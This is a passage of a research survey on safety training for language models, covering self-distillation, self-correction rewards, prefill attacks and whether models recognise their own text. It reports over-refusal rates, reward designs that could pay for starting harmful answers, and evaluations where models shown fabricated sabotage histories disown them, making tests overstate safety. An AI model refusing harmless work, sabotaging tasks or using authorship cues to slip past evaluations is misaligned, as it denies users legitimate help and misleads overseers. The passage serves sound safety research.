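Many models behave more safely if someone tells them to, so a developer without a suitable expert can use an instructed copy of the same model. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, call their version OPSA. It works as follows:

1. The student writes a reply to a request, with no added instruction.
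2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same request and reply, with an instruction in front. For a harmful request, the instruction permits only a brief refusal. For a harmless one, it forbids refusing.
3. At every token of the reply, the copy gives its probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

The quantity to minimise is

Σ KL( copy's probabilities given instruction, request and reply so far ‖ student's probabilities given request and reply so far )

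where the sum runs over the tokens of the student's reply. In their main experiments, Fu and colleagues average this with the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The copy never writes out a correction. Each point in the student's reply serves as a prefix, and the copy's probabilities show how it would continue from there. Because the student never sees the instruction, it has to learn the behaviour itself.

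The method only works if the instruction changes what the copy does. Fu and colleagues measure this with the teacher flip rate, which needs no training:

flip rate = harmful requests answered unsafely without the instruction and safely with it / all harmful requests

Another model wrote 30 instructions, three of which were used to train students. For Qwen3-0.6B, the flip rates for these three were 11%, 71% and 78%. After training, the model gave harmful answers to 73%, 11% and 5%, respectively, of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The order was the same for the other two models. The flip rate can't exceed the share of requests a model answers unsafely to begin with, so it is better for choosing between instructions than for comparing models.

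Fu and colleagues' detailed figures show more over-refusal with stronger instructions, although the paper reports no increase. On one set of harmless requests, Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% after training with the weakest instruction and about 24% with either of the stronger ones. The other two models also refused far more with the stronger instructions. A developer should therefore measure over-refusal along with the flip rate.

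The flip rate is also measured from the beginning of a reply, which is the wrong starting point for recovery training. A copy that refuses from the first word may still continue a harmful answer that is already fifty words long. Calculating the rate from unsafe prefixes would be more informative.

### What OPSA gained, and where

Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on requests from the same collection. One used replies from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The other, called ThinkSafe, used replies that the original model wrote when instructed to refuse, after a guard model removed the unsafe ones. The table shows results averaged over five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

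| Author of the correction | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
| Another model, stored replies | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8 |
| Instructed copy, stored replies (ThinkSafe) | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| Instructed copy, on the student's own replies (OPSA) | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

The second and third rows differ in who writes the correction. The third and fourth rows share the same writer but differ in the states where it supplies training targets. The loss also differs, using single written tokens in the third row and full sets of probabilities in the fourth.

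OPSA beat ThinkSafe on a combined safety score by 8.85 points for R1-Distill-1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, and by 5.49 points for Qwen3-0.6B, but by only 0.30 for Qwen3-8B. The score is 100 minus the average of five percentages, three for harmful answers and two for refusals of harmless requests. About two thirds of OPSA's advantage on R1-Distill-1.5B came from fewer harmful answers, while about 60% of its advantage on Qwen3-0.6B came from fewer needless refusals. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers slightly more often with OPSA than with ThinkSafe.

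Fu and colleagues measured where the instructed copy diverges from the original model on 500 replies that Qwen3-0.6B had written to harmful requests. The divergence peaked in the first ten tokens and faded after about the thirtieth. It was especially large at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". Even with a teacher at every token of the model's own text, most of the correction came in the opening tokens, where ordinary safety training already acts, so on-policy data does not necessarily extend safety beyond them.

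One likely reason is autoregressive consistency, since the copy also reads the harmful text and has little to correct after thirty tokens. Another is that the student soon learns to refuse at once and then stops producing the later parts of harmful answers. Fu and colleagues see the concentration as a strength because it leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone, and the reasoning scores support that. But it is a limitation for a developer who wants the model to recover at any depth.

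OPSA made the models much more resistant to supplied openings. On R1-Distill-1.5B, the average success rate of such attacks was 3.6% with OPSA and 14.3% with ThinkSafe. On the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rates were 0.4% and 8.2%. But these attacks act near the start of the reply, which is where OPSA's training signal is strongest. Against an attacking model that keeps rewriting its prompt, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

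### The model itself, under reward

The case for letting the model write its own corrections draws heavily on SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*). The models answered a mathematics or programming problem, were given an instruction to look for a possible error, and answered again. They had to judge without outside feedback whether the first answer was wrong.

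Kumar and colleagues first tried imitation. They collected many first and second attempts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, then fine-tuned the model either on successful corrections or on its wrong answers paired with right ones. The table shows the results on 500 mathematics problems.

| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
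| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same pairs, plus right answers left unchanged | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation failed in two ways. The first was covariate shift. As training on the pairs continued, the model got better at correcting the stored first attempts, including those on problems outside the training set, but worse at correcting its own new attempts. The second was what Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to repeat its first answer with few or no changes. In the fourth row, the model corrected no wrong answers and changed no right answers to wrong ones.

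The programming results show the covariate shift most clearly, because fine-tuning on pairs made Gemini 1.0 Pro much better at repairing another model's mistakes but worse at repairing its own. It repaired 47.3% of a stored set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2 before training and 59.8% after fine-tuning on pairs, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. On its own programs, a second attempt gained 3.0 points before training and 12.2 points after SCoRe, but lost 1.8 points after fine-tuning on pairs.

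Reinforcement learning deals with the covariate shift, because the model practises on its current mistakes, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward by answering correctly the first time and keeping that answer, just as a model in safety training can by never entering an unsafe state.

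SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards the second attempt while a KL penalty holds the first attempt close to the original model's, so the model keeps making mistakes to practise on. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement:

reward for second attempt = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. Without the first stage, the gain from the second attempt fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6.

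Most of SCoRe's improvement in mathematics came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. It still fixed only about one in seven of its wrong first answers, compared with one in ten before. In programming it did learn to fix more, and the share of all problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

Copying the bonus into safety training would be risky. If α is 2, a wrong attempt followed by a right one gets a total reward of 3, while two right attempts get 2. The mathematics model didn't learn to exploit this, since its first attempts still became more accurate. But a safety reward of the same form would be higher for starting a harmful answer and turning back than for never starting one. RECAP and Self-ReSET avoid this problem because they reward only the final answer and leave the unsafe prefix out of the loss.

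Later work has mostly extended SCoRe to other tasks and algorithms. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to correct code that reproduces a chart. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) interprets the results of another method, S²R, as evidence that reinforcement learning makes self-correction usable. S²R still begins with supervised examples, according to *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026). Written examples may therefore be useful early in training even if training should not end with them, which fits the order that worked best for Sel and colleagues in safety.

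### Teachers in states they would never reach

Training in the student's own states creates a problem for any teacher. The further the student goes wrong, the less its history resembles anything the teacher would have written, and the teacher's advice may be worse there. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, call this the prefix trap. They compare the loss a developer would like to minimise, which measures the student against ideal actions in the states it reaches, with the loss that training actually uses. The gap is at most

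Σ [ 2B × TV(student's histories, training histories) + average teacher error on the training histories ]

The sum is over the turns, and B is the largest possible loss against the ideal action at one turn. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. Training on the student's histories makes the first term zero but may make the second large, while training on the teacher's histories does the opposite.

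The ReOPD method mostly allows the first kind of error. It replays a recorded teacher run up to some turn, lets the student write the next action, and trains the student towards the teacher's probabilities for that action. The student never runs a tool during training, which makes training at least four times faster. ReOPD picks turn t with probability proportional to 0.6^t, so in a long recorded run, about 78% of the practice falls on the first three turns.

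In mathematics with a Python tool, ReOPD beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 0.3 to 2.7 points in all four pairings of teacher and student. The two methods were level in search tasks. Liao and colleagues attribute the gains to unreliable teachers and say that they are largest when teacher and student are furthest apart. If that means furthest apart in ability, their scores don't fit the claim well, because the 4-billion-parameter student's gain was 2.7 points with the weakest teacher and 1.4 with the strongest. ReOPD also concentrates on early turns, which may by itself explain part of its advantage.

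Another of their experiments tests reliability more directly by keeping the same teacher and changing only the model that wrote the histories. The student did best when the teacher had written them. It did worse when a stronger model had, because those histories, though better, were ones the teacher would never have produced.

Several other papers find the same weakness. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) shows it in a simple navigation task, where the teacher's feedback becomes noisier away from the teacher's usual path. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) finds that student text becomes steadily less predictable to the teacher as a run goes on, and that longer training doesn't help. To address this, it mixes in teacher turns and gradually withdraws them, much as Li and colleagues do. *UOPD* (2026) uses the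 teacher's uncertainty to guide when the teacher should act.

*Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) gives a different cause: the teacher stops endorsing the student's run at the first wrong action, whatever the turn number or length. Both findings can be true, since a later turn is more likely to come after an error. But if the error is the cause, a schedule that simply favours early turns will keep early turns that follow an error and discard late turns that don't.

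A developer can measure a teacher's reliability directly. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stops a student partway through a mathematics problem, has the teacher complete the solution 16 times, and counts how often the teacher gets the right answer. A student that imitated the teacher perfectly from that point would do just as well. The same test would work for safety, with unsafe prefixes in place of half-finished solutions and safe completions in place of right answers.

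### What another model's text does to other abilities

Supervised fine-tuning on another model's corrections also teaches things unrelated to safety. If ten tokens in a 500-token reply determine whether it refuses, training still raises the probability of the other 490, which reflect the other model's style, length and habits of reasoning.

In Fu and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning on the external model's replies lowered the average reasoning score by 4.5 points. Fine-tuning on stored replies from the instructed copy lowered it by 3.5, and OPSA lowered it by 0.4. The loss from training on the external model's replies varied greatly between models. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 51.7 to 39.1, while Qwen3-8B didn't fall at all. On two of the five models, the copy's stored replies lowered the score more than the external model's did, so using text from the same model doesn't guarantee that reasoning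 is preserved.

Training on the external teacher's replies could also make a model less safe. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 27% of requests before this training and 34% afterwards. A larger model is not necessarily safer, and a student can learn its teacher's weaknesses along with its refusals.

Mixing the original model's replies to ordinary requests into the training data, as Qi and colleagues did in every batch, can limit the loss of ability. A short final round of fine-tuning on such replies can also restore much of what was lost, sometimes with only a few hundred examples. This suggests that training on another model's text partly suppresses abilities without erasing them. However, if the original model had a hidden bad behavior, training on its replies might bring that back too.

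Training a model on its own text can also make it worse. When Lauffer and colleagues trained their larger student on its own complete runs, its performance dropped sharply, even though they had kept only successful runs and removed repetitive ones. Training a model on its own replies to ordinary requests mostly preserves its existing behavior. But long agent runs contain many poor steps even when they succeed, and fine-tuning reinforces all of them.

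### Matching the author to the situation

| Situation | Author to try first | What to measure before training |
|---|---|---|
| The model almost never recovers, but a stronger model does | Expert | How often the expert recovers from the student's own unsafe prefixes |
| An agent works over many turns in an environment that can be reset | Expert that takes over or marks each turn | How many successful runs contain loops or harmful steps |
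| The model refuses when told to, but not otherwise | Instructed copy | The flip rate from unsafe prefixes, and refusals of harmless requests |
| A small model must keep its reasoning ability | Instructed copy, applied to the model's own replies | Reasoning scores before training, as a baseline |
| The model recovers in some attempts, and a grader can judge the result | The model itself, under reward | The share of prefixes with both successful and failed attempts |
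| Neither the model nor any available teacher recovers | A person who writes the first words of the correction | Whether recovery becomes possible from a shorter prefix |

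## Testing whether recovery carries over to the model's own failures

Developers usually test recovery by supplying a harmful opening to the model's response and counting how often the model recovers. A model can score well by learning to recover from any harmful text, or only from harmful text that looks like someone else wrote it. A model that has learned the narrower rule will fail to recover when it wrote the harmful text itself.

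### How training could favour the wrong rule

Training can make a skill depend on a surface cue. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on an equal mix of replies from two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. The questions are identical apart from the label. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A raised accuracy on those questions from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always replied as Alice.

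This model was designed to fail, so it doesn't tell us how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way. The theory behind it is still useful for recovery. Barzdukas and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies and assume that training changes only the weight w of each one. If policies i and j both earn the best available reward, then

rate of change of log(w_i / w_j) = (w_i − w_j) × (best reward − average reward)

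The policy that starts out more common therefore pulls further ahead, although it earns no more than the other.

Suppose that, before recovery training, a model recovers from any harmful text with weight 0.1, recovers only from foreign-looking harmful text with weight 0.3, and never recovers with weight 0.6. It then recovers from 40% of supplied prefixes and 10% of its own failures. The model is trained on supplied prefixes until it recovers from 99% of them. The rule that depends on foreign-looking text now has a weight of about 0.95 and the general rule about 0.04, so recovery from the model's own failures has fallen from 10% to about 4%. If the starting weights of these two rules are swapped, the trained model recovers from about 95% of its own failures, with the same score on supplied prefixes.

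Real training also changes the policies, so these numbers show only that the problem is possible. How serious it is depends on whether models can tell their own text from other text, and whether that ability affects what they write next.

### Do models recognise their own text?

Models respond differently to their own text than to other models' text, even when nobody asks them about it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Five chat models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference.

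The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Most recovery experiments have used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they may understate how much a larger model could rely on foreign-looking text.

Part of the effect comes from surprise. Asvin G. and Lindsey found an internal signal that tracks how unexpected the latest token was, and artificially strengthening it made the model less certain about the next token. This uncertainty could inflate recovery scores on supplied text even if the model has learned no rule about who wrote it. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of turning back at each token of its own harmful text, and a 0.5% chance when unfamiliar text has made it less certain. Over 100 tokens, it would turn back from about 10% of its own harmful answers and about 39% of the supplied ones.

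Models can sometimes also report that a reply isn't theirs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put an unlikely word in a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open-weight models the same question after starting their replies for them with harmful text. On average, the models described 25.3% of these prefilled replies as intended. Qwen3-14B distinguished prefilled replies from ordinary ones best, but it still described 12.7% of the prefilled replies as intended, compared with about 87% of its ordinary ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters barely distinguished the two.

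Several of these models may have been reacting to harmful content rather than to who wrote it. When the supplied opening was harmless, the Qwen models claimed prefilled and ordinary replies as their own about equally often, though the two larger Gemma models still disowned the prefilled ones. Nguyen and colleagues also edited six models to remove an internal pattern associated with refusing, and the difference in how often they claimed the two kinds of reply shrank to nearly zero in all six. Removing random patterns also narrowed the difference in some models, so refusal isn't the whole explanation.

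Training a model to recognise supplied text can make it less safe. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to answer the question about intent correctly. Prefill attacks then succeeded more often on most of them, by as much as 28.6 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B. The training loss covered only the answer to the later question, but the same weights also determine how the model continues a harmful opening.

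### Noticing a prefix and turning back from it

A model that stops partway through a harmful answer could be reacting to the harm or to the foreign text. To separate the two, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used questions with no harm in them at all:

1. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters.
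2. Each model answered every question in seven different wordings. The researchers kept the questions to which it gave the same answer all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.
3. They inserted text that argued for the other option. It went into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or a complete earlier reply.
4. The model continued, and a judge recorded whether its final choice went against the inserted text. Wang and colleagues call this resistance.
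5. They then asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. They call a correct "not me" detection.

When asked to answer without reasoning first, Opus 4.5 caught about 35% of the replies with altered reasoning and never flagged a genuine one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on altered and genuine replies, was 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the most effective prompt, it caught 95% of the altered replies.

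It resisted 48.6% of the altered reasoning. The published figures imply roughly this breakdown:

| Opus 4.5, altered reasoning | Resisted | Followed the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Said the text was not its own | 24% | 11% |
| Said the text was its own | 25% | 40% |

About half of the resistance therefore came without detection. Across all eight models, the three places for inserting text and both directions of argument, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. But this correlation compares average rates, and an individual model can still resist more often when it detects the inserted text. In the table, Opus 4.5 resisted 69% of the time when it later said the text was foreign and 38% when it didn't.

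That doesn't mean noticing the text caused the resistance. The model was asked about authorship after it had continued, so a reversal could itself have made the earlier text look suspicious. Half of the explanations Opus 4.5 gave for suspecting planted earlier replies cited a contradiction between the reply and its final answer.

Wang and colleagues also had other models reword text that the tested model had written, without changing the argument. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, and the other four models detected almost nothing. Rewording had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended instead on whether the text argued against the model's own preference, which multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32 across all eight models. Part of this effect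 comes from how resistance is measured, because a model has no reason to turn back from text that argues for what it already prefers.

Resistance depends more on what the text says than on how it sounds, which is encouraging for recovery training. In the earlier example, the general rule may well start with the larger weight. But none of these models was trained on recovery examples for the test, and a taste in video games is a much weaker motive than avoiding harm.

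Models can also use signs of authorship when those signs are useful. When a system prompt warned Opus 4.5 that someone might have inserted text, its resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. If every harmful prefix in recovery training comes from another model, the training could similarly teach the model being trained to rely on those signs.

### When a test asks a model to continue misconduct

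Some safety tests give a model a history in which it appears to have misbehaved, for example by sabotaging a task, and measure whether it continues. These misalignment-continuation tests are attractive because serious misconduct is hard to produce on demand. Wang and colleagues cite 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, which describe a model's safety testing at release, as examples of evaluations that use prefills.

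If a model stops because it can tell that the supplied misconduct isn't its own, the test makes it look safer than it is. When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 about authorship after such a test, it denied having written 88% of the supplied histories. They had no comparable histories of real misconduct by Opus 4.5, so they couldn't measure how often it would deny having written its own.

On ordinary software-repair work, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the histories it saw, including most of its own successful ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a history if the repair had succeeded. This control matters because a model with either habit could disown misconduct without recognising who wrote it.

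The format of a history can also reveal that someone has edited it. The testing software had inserted hidden tags into messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a reason for suspicion. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. Even with clean formatting, Opus 4.5 did well on software histories and little better than chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse.

In a more controlled test, 14 models read the same conversations, some with one assistant reply replaced. Opus 4.6 was the best at spotting replacements. Given one original and one replaced reply, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But when the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so unprompted. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), an earlier post by some of the same researchers,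 also describes the ability as inconsistent and rarely spontaneous.

A high detection rate therefore doesn't prove that a continuation test is invalid, because a model may recognise foreign text when asked but otherwise ignore that it is foreign. The test may also be invalid even if the model doesn't comment on the text. In the preference experiments, Opus 4.5 said openly that something was wrong with the earlier text in only 27% of the replies in which it resisted. In many of the others, it returned to its usual answer without comment. A developer can get better evidence by changing the style of the supplied history while keeping the misconduct the same, and checking whether the model continues the misconduct more often.

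### Planted mistakes and the model's own mistakes

Outside safety, researchers have compared practice on planted mistakes with performance on a model's own mistakes. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into a conversation, either as a user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier replies. Models often repeated these answers, even those picked at random from the wrong options. Clearly, models don't recover by default just because the conversation contains text they would have been unlikely to write.

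They then trained three small models with reinforcement learning on questions with planted mistakes. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy by a relative 43% when the tests planted mistakes in the model's earlier replies, and by a relative 60% when the mistakes came from the user. The gains were much smaller when the models made the mistakes themselves. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Social IQA, a test of everyday social reasoning that the models were not trained on.

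| Model | Training | With three planted mistakes | First attempt, nothing planted | After three attempts of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 55.8 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With planted mistakes | 62.2 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 45.5 | 49.6 | 66.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | With planted mistakes | 61.8 | 50.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 54.4 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | With planted mistakes | 62.5 | 73.3 | 75.9 |

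With planted mistakes, the gains were 6 to 16 points. After three attempts of the model's own, they were 2 points or less. (The figures for Qwen2.5-3B's own attempts are identical for both kinds of training, which may be a copying error.)

On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2-2B improved on its own mistakes, but it may have learned the shortcut of avoiding any answer already in the conversation. After the new training, it got 14.1% right with nothing planted and 33.8% right with three planted mistakes. Each question has four options, so ruling out the planted answer and guessing among the rest would give 33.3%. Avoiding earlier answers would also help the model change its own answer on later attempts. Nam and colleagues don't test this explanation.

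A safety-trained model could take a similar shortcut by abandoning any response that someone else started. Tests that use only harmful prefixes would never reveal this, because abandoning the response is always correct in those tests. Developers therefore also need to give the model harmless prefixes and check that it continues them.

Nam and colleagues offer another explanation for the small gains. Planted mistakes often appear in questions the model could have answered, while its own mistakes occur on questions it finds hard. Training can teach it to ignore a bad suggestion, but not necessarily to solve the problem. This matters less in safety, where a model that notices the harm can refuse without solving anything. Recovery could therefore carry over better in safety than it did in these experiments.

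The position of the mistake also differs. Nam and colleagues inserted complete replies into the conversation and had the model write a new one, whereas recovery training usually has the model continue from the middle of a reply.

### Learning from another model's correct work

The back-generalization that Setlur and colleagues found in mathematics gives more support for training on supplied prefixes. Llama-3.1-8B learned about as much from partial solutions written by Qwen3-4B as from its own, although the Qwen text was less like what Llama would write.

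Accuracy rose first at prefix lengths similar to those used in training, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix. When all the training prefixes were very long, the model needed many more training steps before it improved with no prefix. If safety training works the same way, a model that practises recovering only late in harmful answers may be slow to get better at recovering early in them.

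The prefix's content mattered more than who wrote it. In one experiment, the model practised a hard problem with a different problem and its full solution in the prefix. When both problems needed the same strategy, the model solved the practised problem within four attempts 63% of the time and the problem in the prefix 60% of the time, although it had never practised the latter. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the practised problem alone reached 18%. Unrelated problems brought no such gain. This suggests that recovery training should use prefixes that resemble the model's own failures in the kind of harm and the argument, even if another model writes them.

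But the mathematics prefixes came from correct solutions, whereas the model is meant to abandon a safety prefix. As with RECAP, the tests from scratch also don't show whether the model recovers after it makes a mistake.

### A proposed test

Unlike the comparison between Self-ReSET and RECAP, the experiment proposed below would change only the source of the training prefixes.

1. Take two reasoning models, A and B, of similar size and from different developers. Both should have weak safety training, so that they fail often enough to provide material.
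2. Both models respond to the same harmful requests. A guard model cuts each piece of unsafe reasoning at the point where it turns unsafe.
3. Keep only the requests on which both models failed. Pair the two prefixes for each request so that they have similar lengths and the same severity, as rated by judges who don't know which model wrote them.
4. Train one copy of A on A's prefixes and another copy on B's. Do the same with B. All four runs use the same requests, reward, number of attempts and number of updates, and the prefixes stay fixed throughout.
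5. Test every copy on new requests with prefixes from a third model, with self-generated prefixes and with no prefix.
6. Measure over-refusal on harmless requests that sound dangerous, with and without a harmless opening written by someone else.

Using two models guards against a hidden difference between the two sets of text. If A's prefixes simply make better training material, both models will do better with them. If self-generated prefixes are better, A will do better with A's and B with B's. The average advantage of self-generated prefixes is

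½ × [ (A trained on A's − A trained on B's) + (B trained on B's − B trained on A's) ]

where each term is the score of one trained copy on the same test.

The two sets can match in severity and still differ in difficulty. A model may recover more often from foreign text even before training, which changes how many groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. Researchers should report the starting recovery rates and give each run the same number of these mixed groups. They shouldn't discard prefixes to make the rates match, because an easier start on foreign text may be part of the effect they want to measure.

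Using fixed prefixes separates the effect of their source from that of their age. An extra run that keeps replacing the model's own prefixes with new ones, as Self-ReSET does, would show how much fresh prefixes help.

Measuring recovery from self-generated prefixes needs the most care because, after training, the two copies of A will fail on different requests, so their recovery rates wouldn't be comparable. Both copies should continue from the same pool of new failures from both. Distinguishing a recovery rate of 70% from one of 80% takes about 290 independent prefixes per copy, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each run should also be repeated with different random seeds to average out chance differences.

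The table shows made-up results for model A. The first two rows are the same in every scenario, and each of the other four rows is a possible outcome for the copy trained on B's prefixes.

| Model A | Recovers, third model's prefix | Recovers, self-generated prefix | Safe answers, no prefix | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery training | 30% | 20% | 80% | 3% |
| Trained on A's prefixes | 80% | 88% | 97% | 4% |
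| Trained on B's: recovery carries over | 95% | 84% | 96% | 4% |
| Trained on B's: recovery stays with supplied text | 95% | 24% | 81% | 4% |
| Trained on B's: the model avoids unsafe reasoning | 95% | 24% | 96% | 4% |
| Trained on B's: the model refuses more of everything | 97% | 90% | 99% | 30% |

If recovery carries over, developers can keep using supplied prefixes, which are easier to obtain and don't run out as the model improves. The four-point gap from the copy trained on A's prefixes would rarely justify the effort of collecting more failures.

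If the model learns to recover only from text supplied to it, a test that uses only other models' prefixes would greatly overstate its safety. The model would show a 95% recovery rate on the test but be hardly any safer when it writes the whole response itself.

A model that learns to avoid unsafe reasoning can score 96% without a prefix and still be poor at recovering. In this row, its reasoning turns unsafe on 5% of requests, down from 25% before training, and it fails to recover in 76% of those cases. This may be good enough for ordinary use, but an unusual prompt or later fine-tuning could make unsafe reasoning common again, and the model would then usually fail to recover.

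The model with the best safety scores in the table also refuses nearly a third of harmless requests, so it may have learned little about harm. Testing it on the harmless openings would show whether it turns back from any supplied text, harmful or not.

Even if authorship doesn't matter, A might recover poorly from its own prefixes because B's failures don't include some of the ways A goes wrong. The density-ratio bound gives no guarantee for those cases. Researchers could test this by having B reword A's failures while keeping their content. If A's recovery rate then rises from 24% to nearly 95%, A is relying on style. If it stays near 24%, the training prefixes probably missed those kinds of failure, and more varied prefixes would be a better remedy than switching to A's own.

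Researchers should repeat the experiment with models of about 8 and 70 billion parameters. Larger models are better at recognising their own text, so a reassuring result at 8 billion might not hold at 70 billion.
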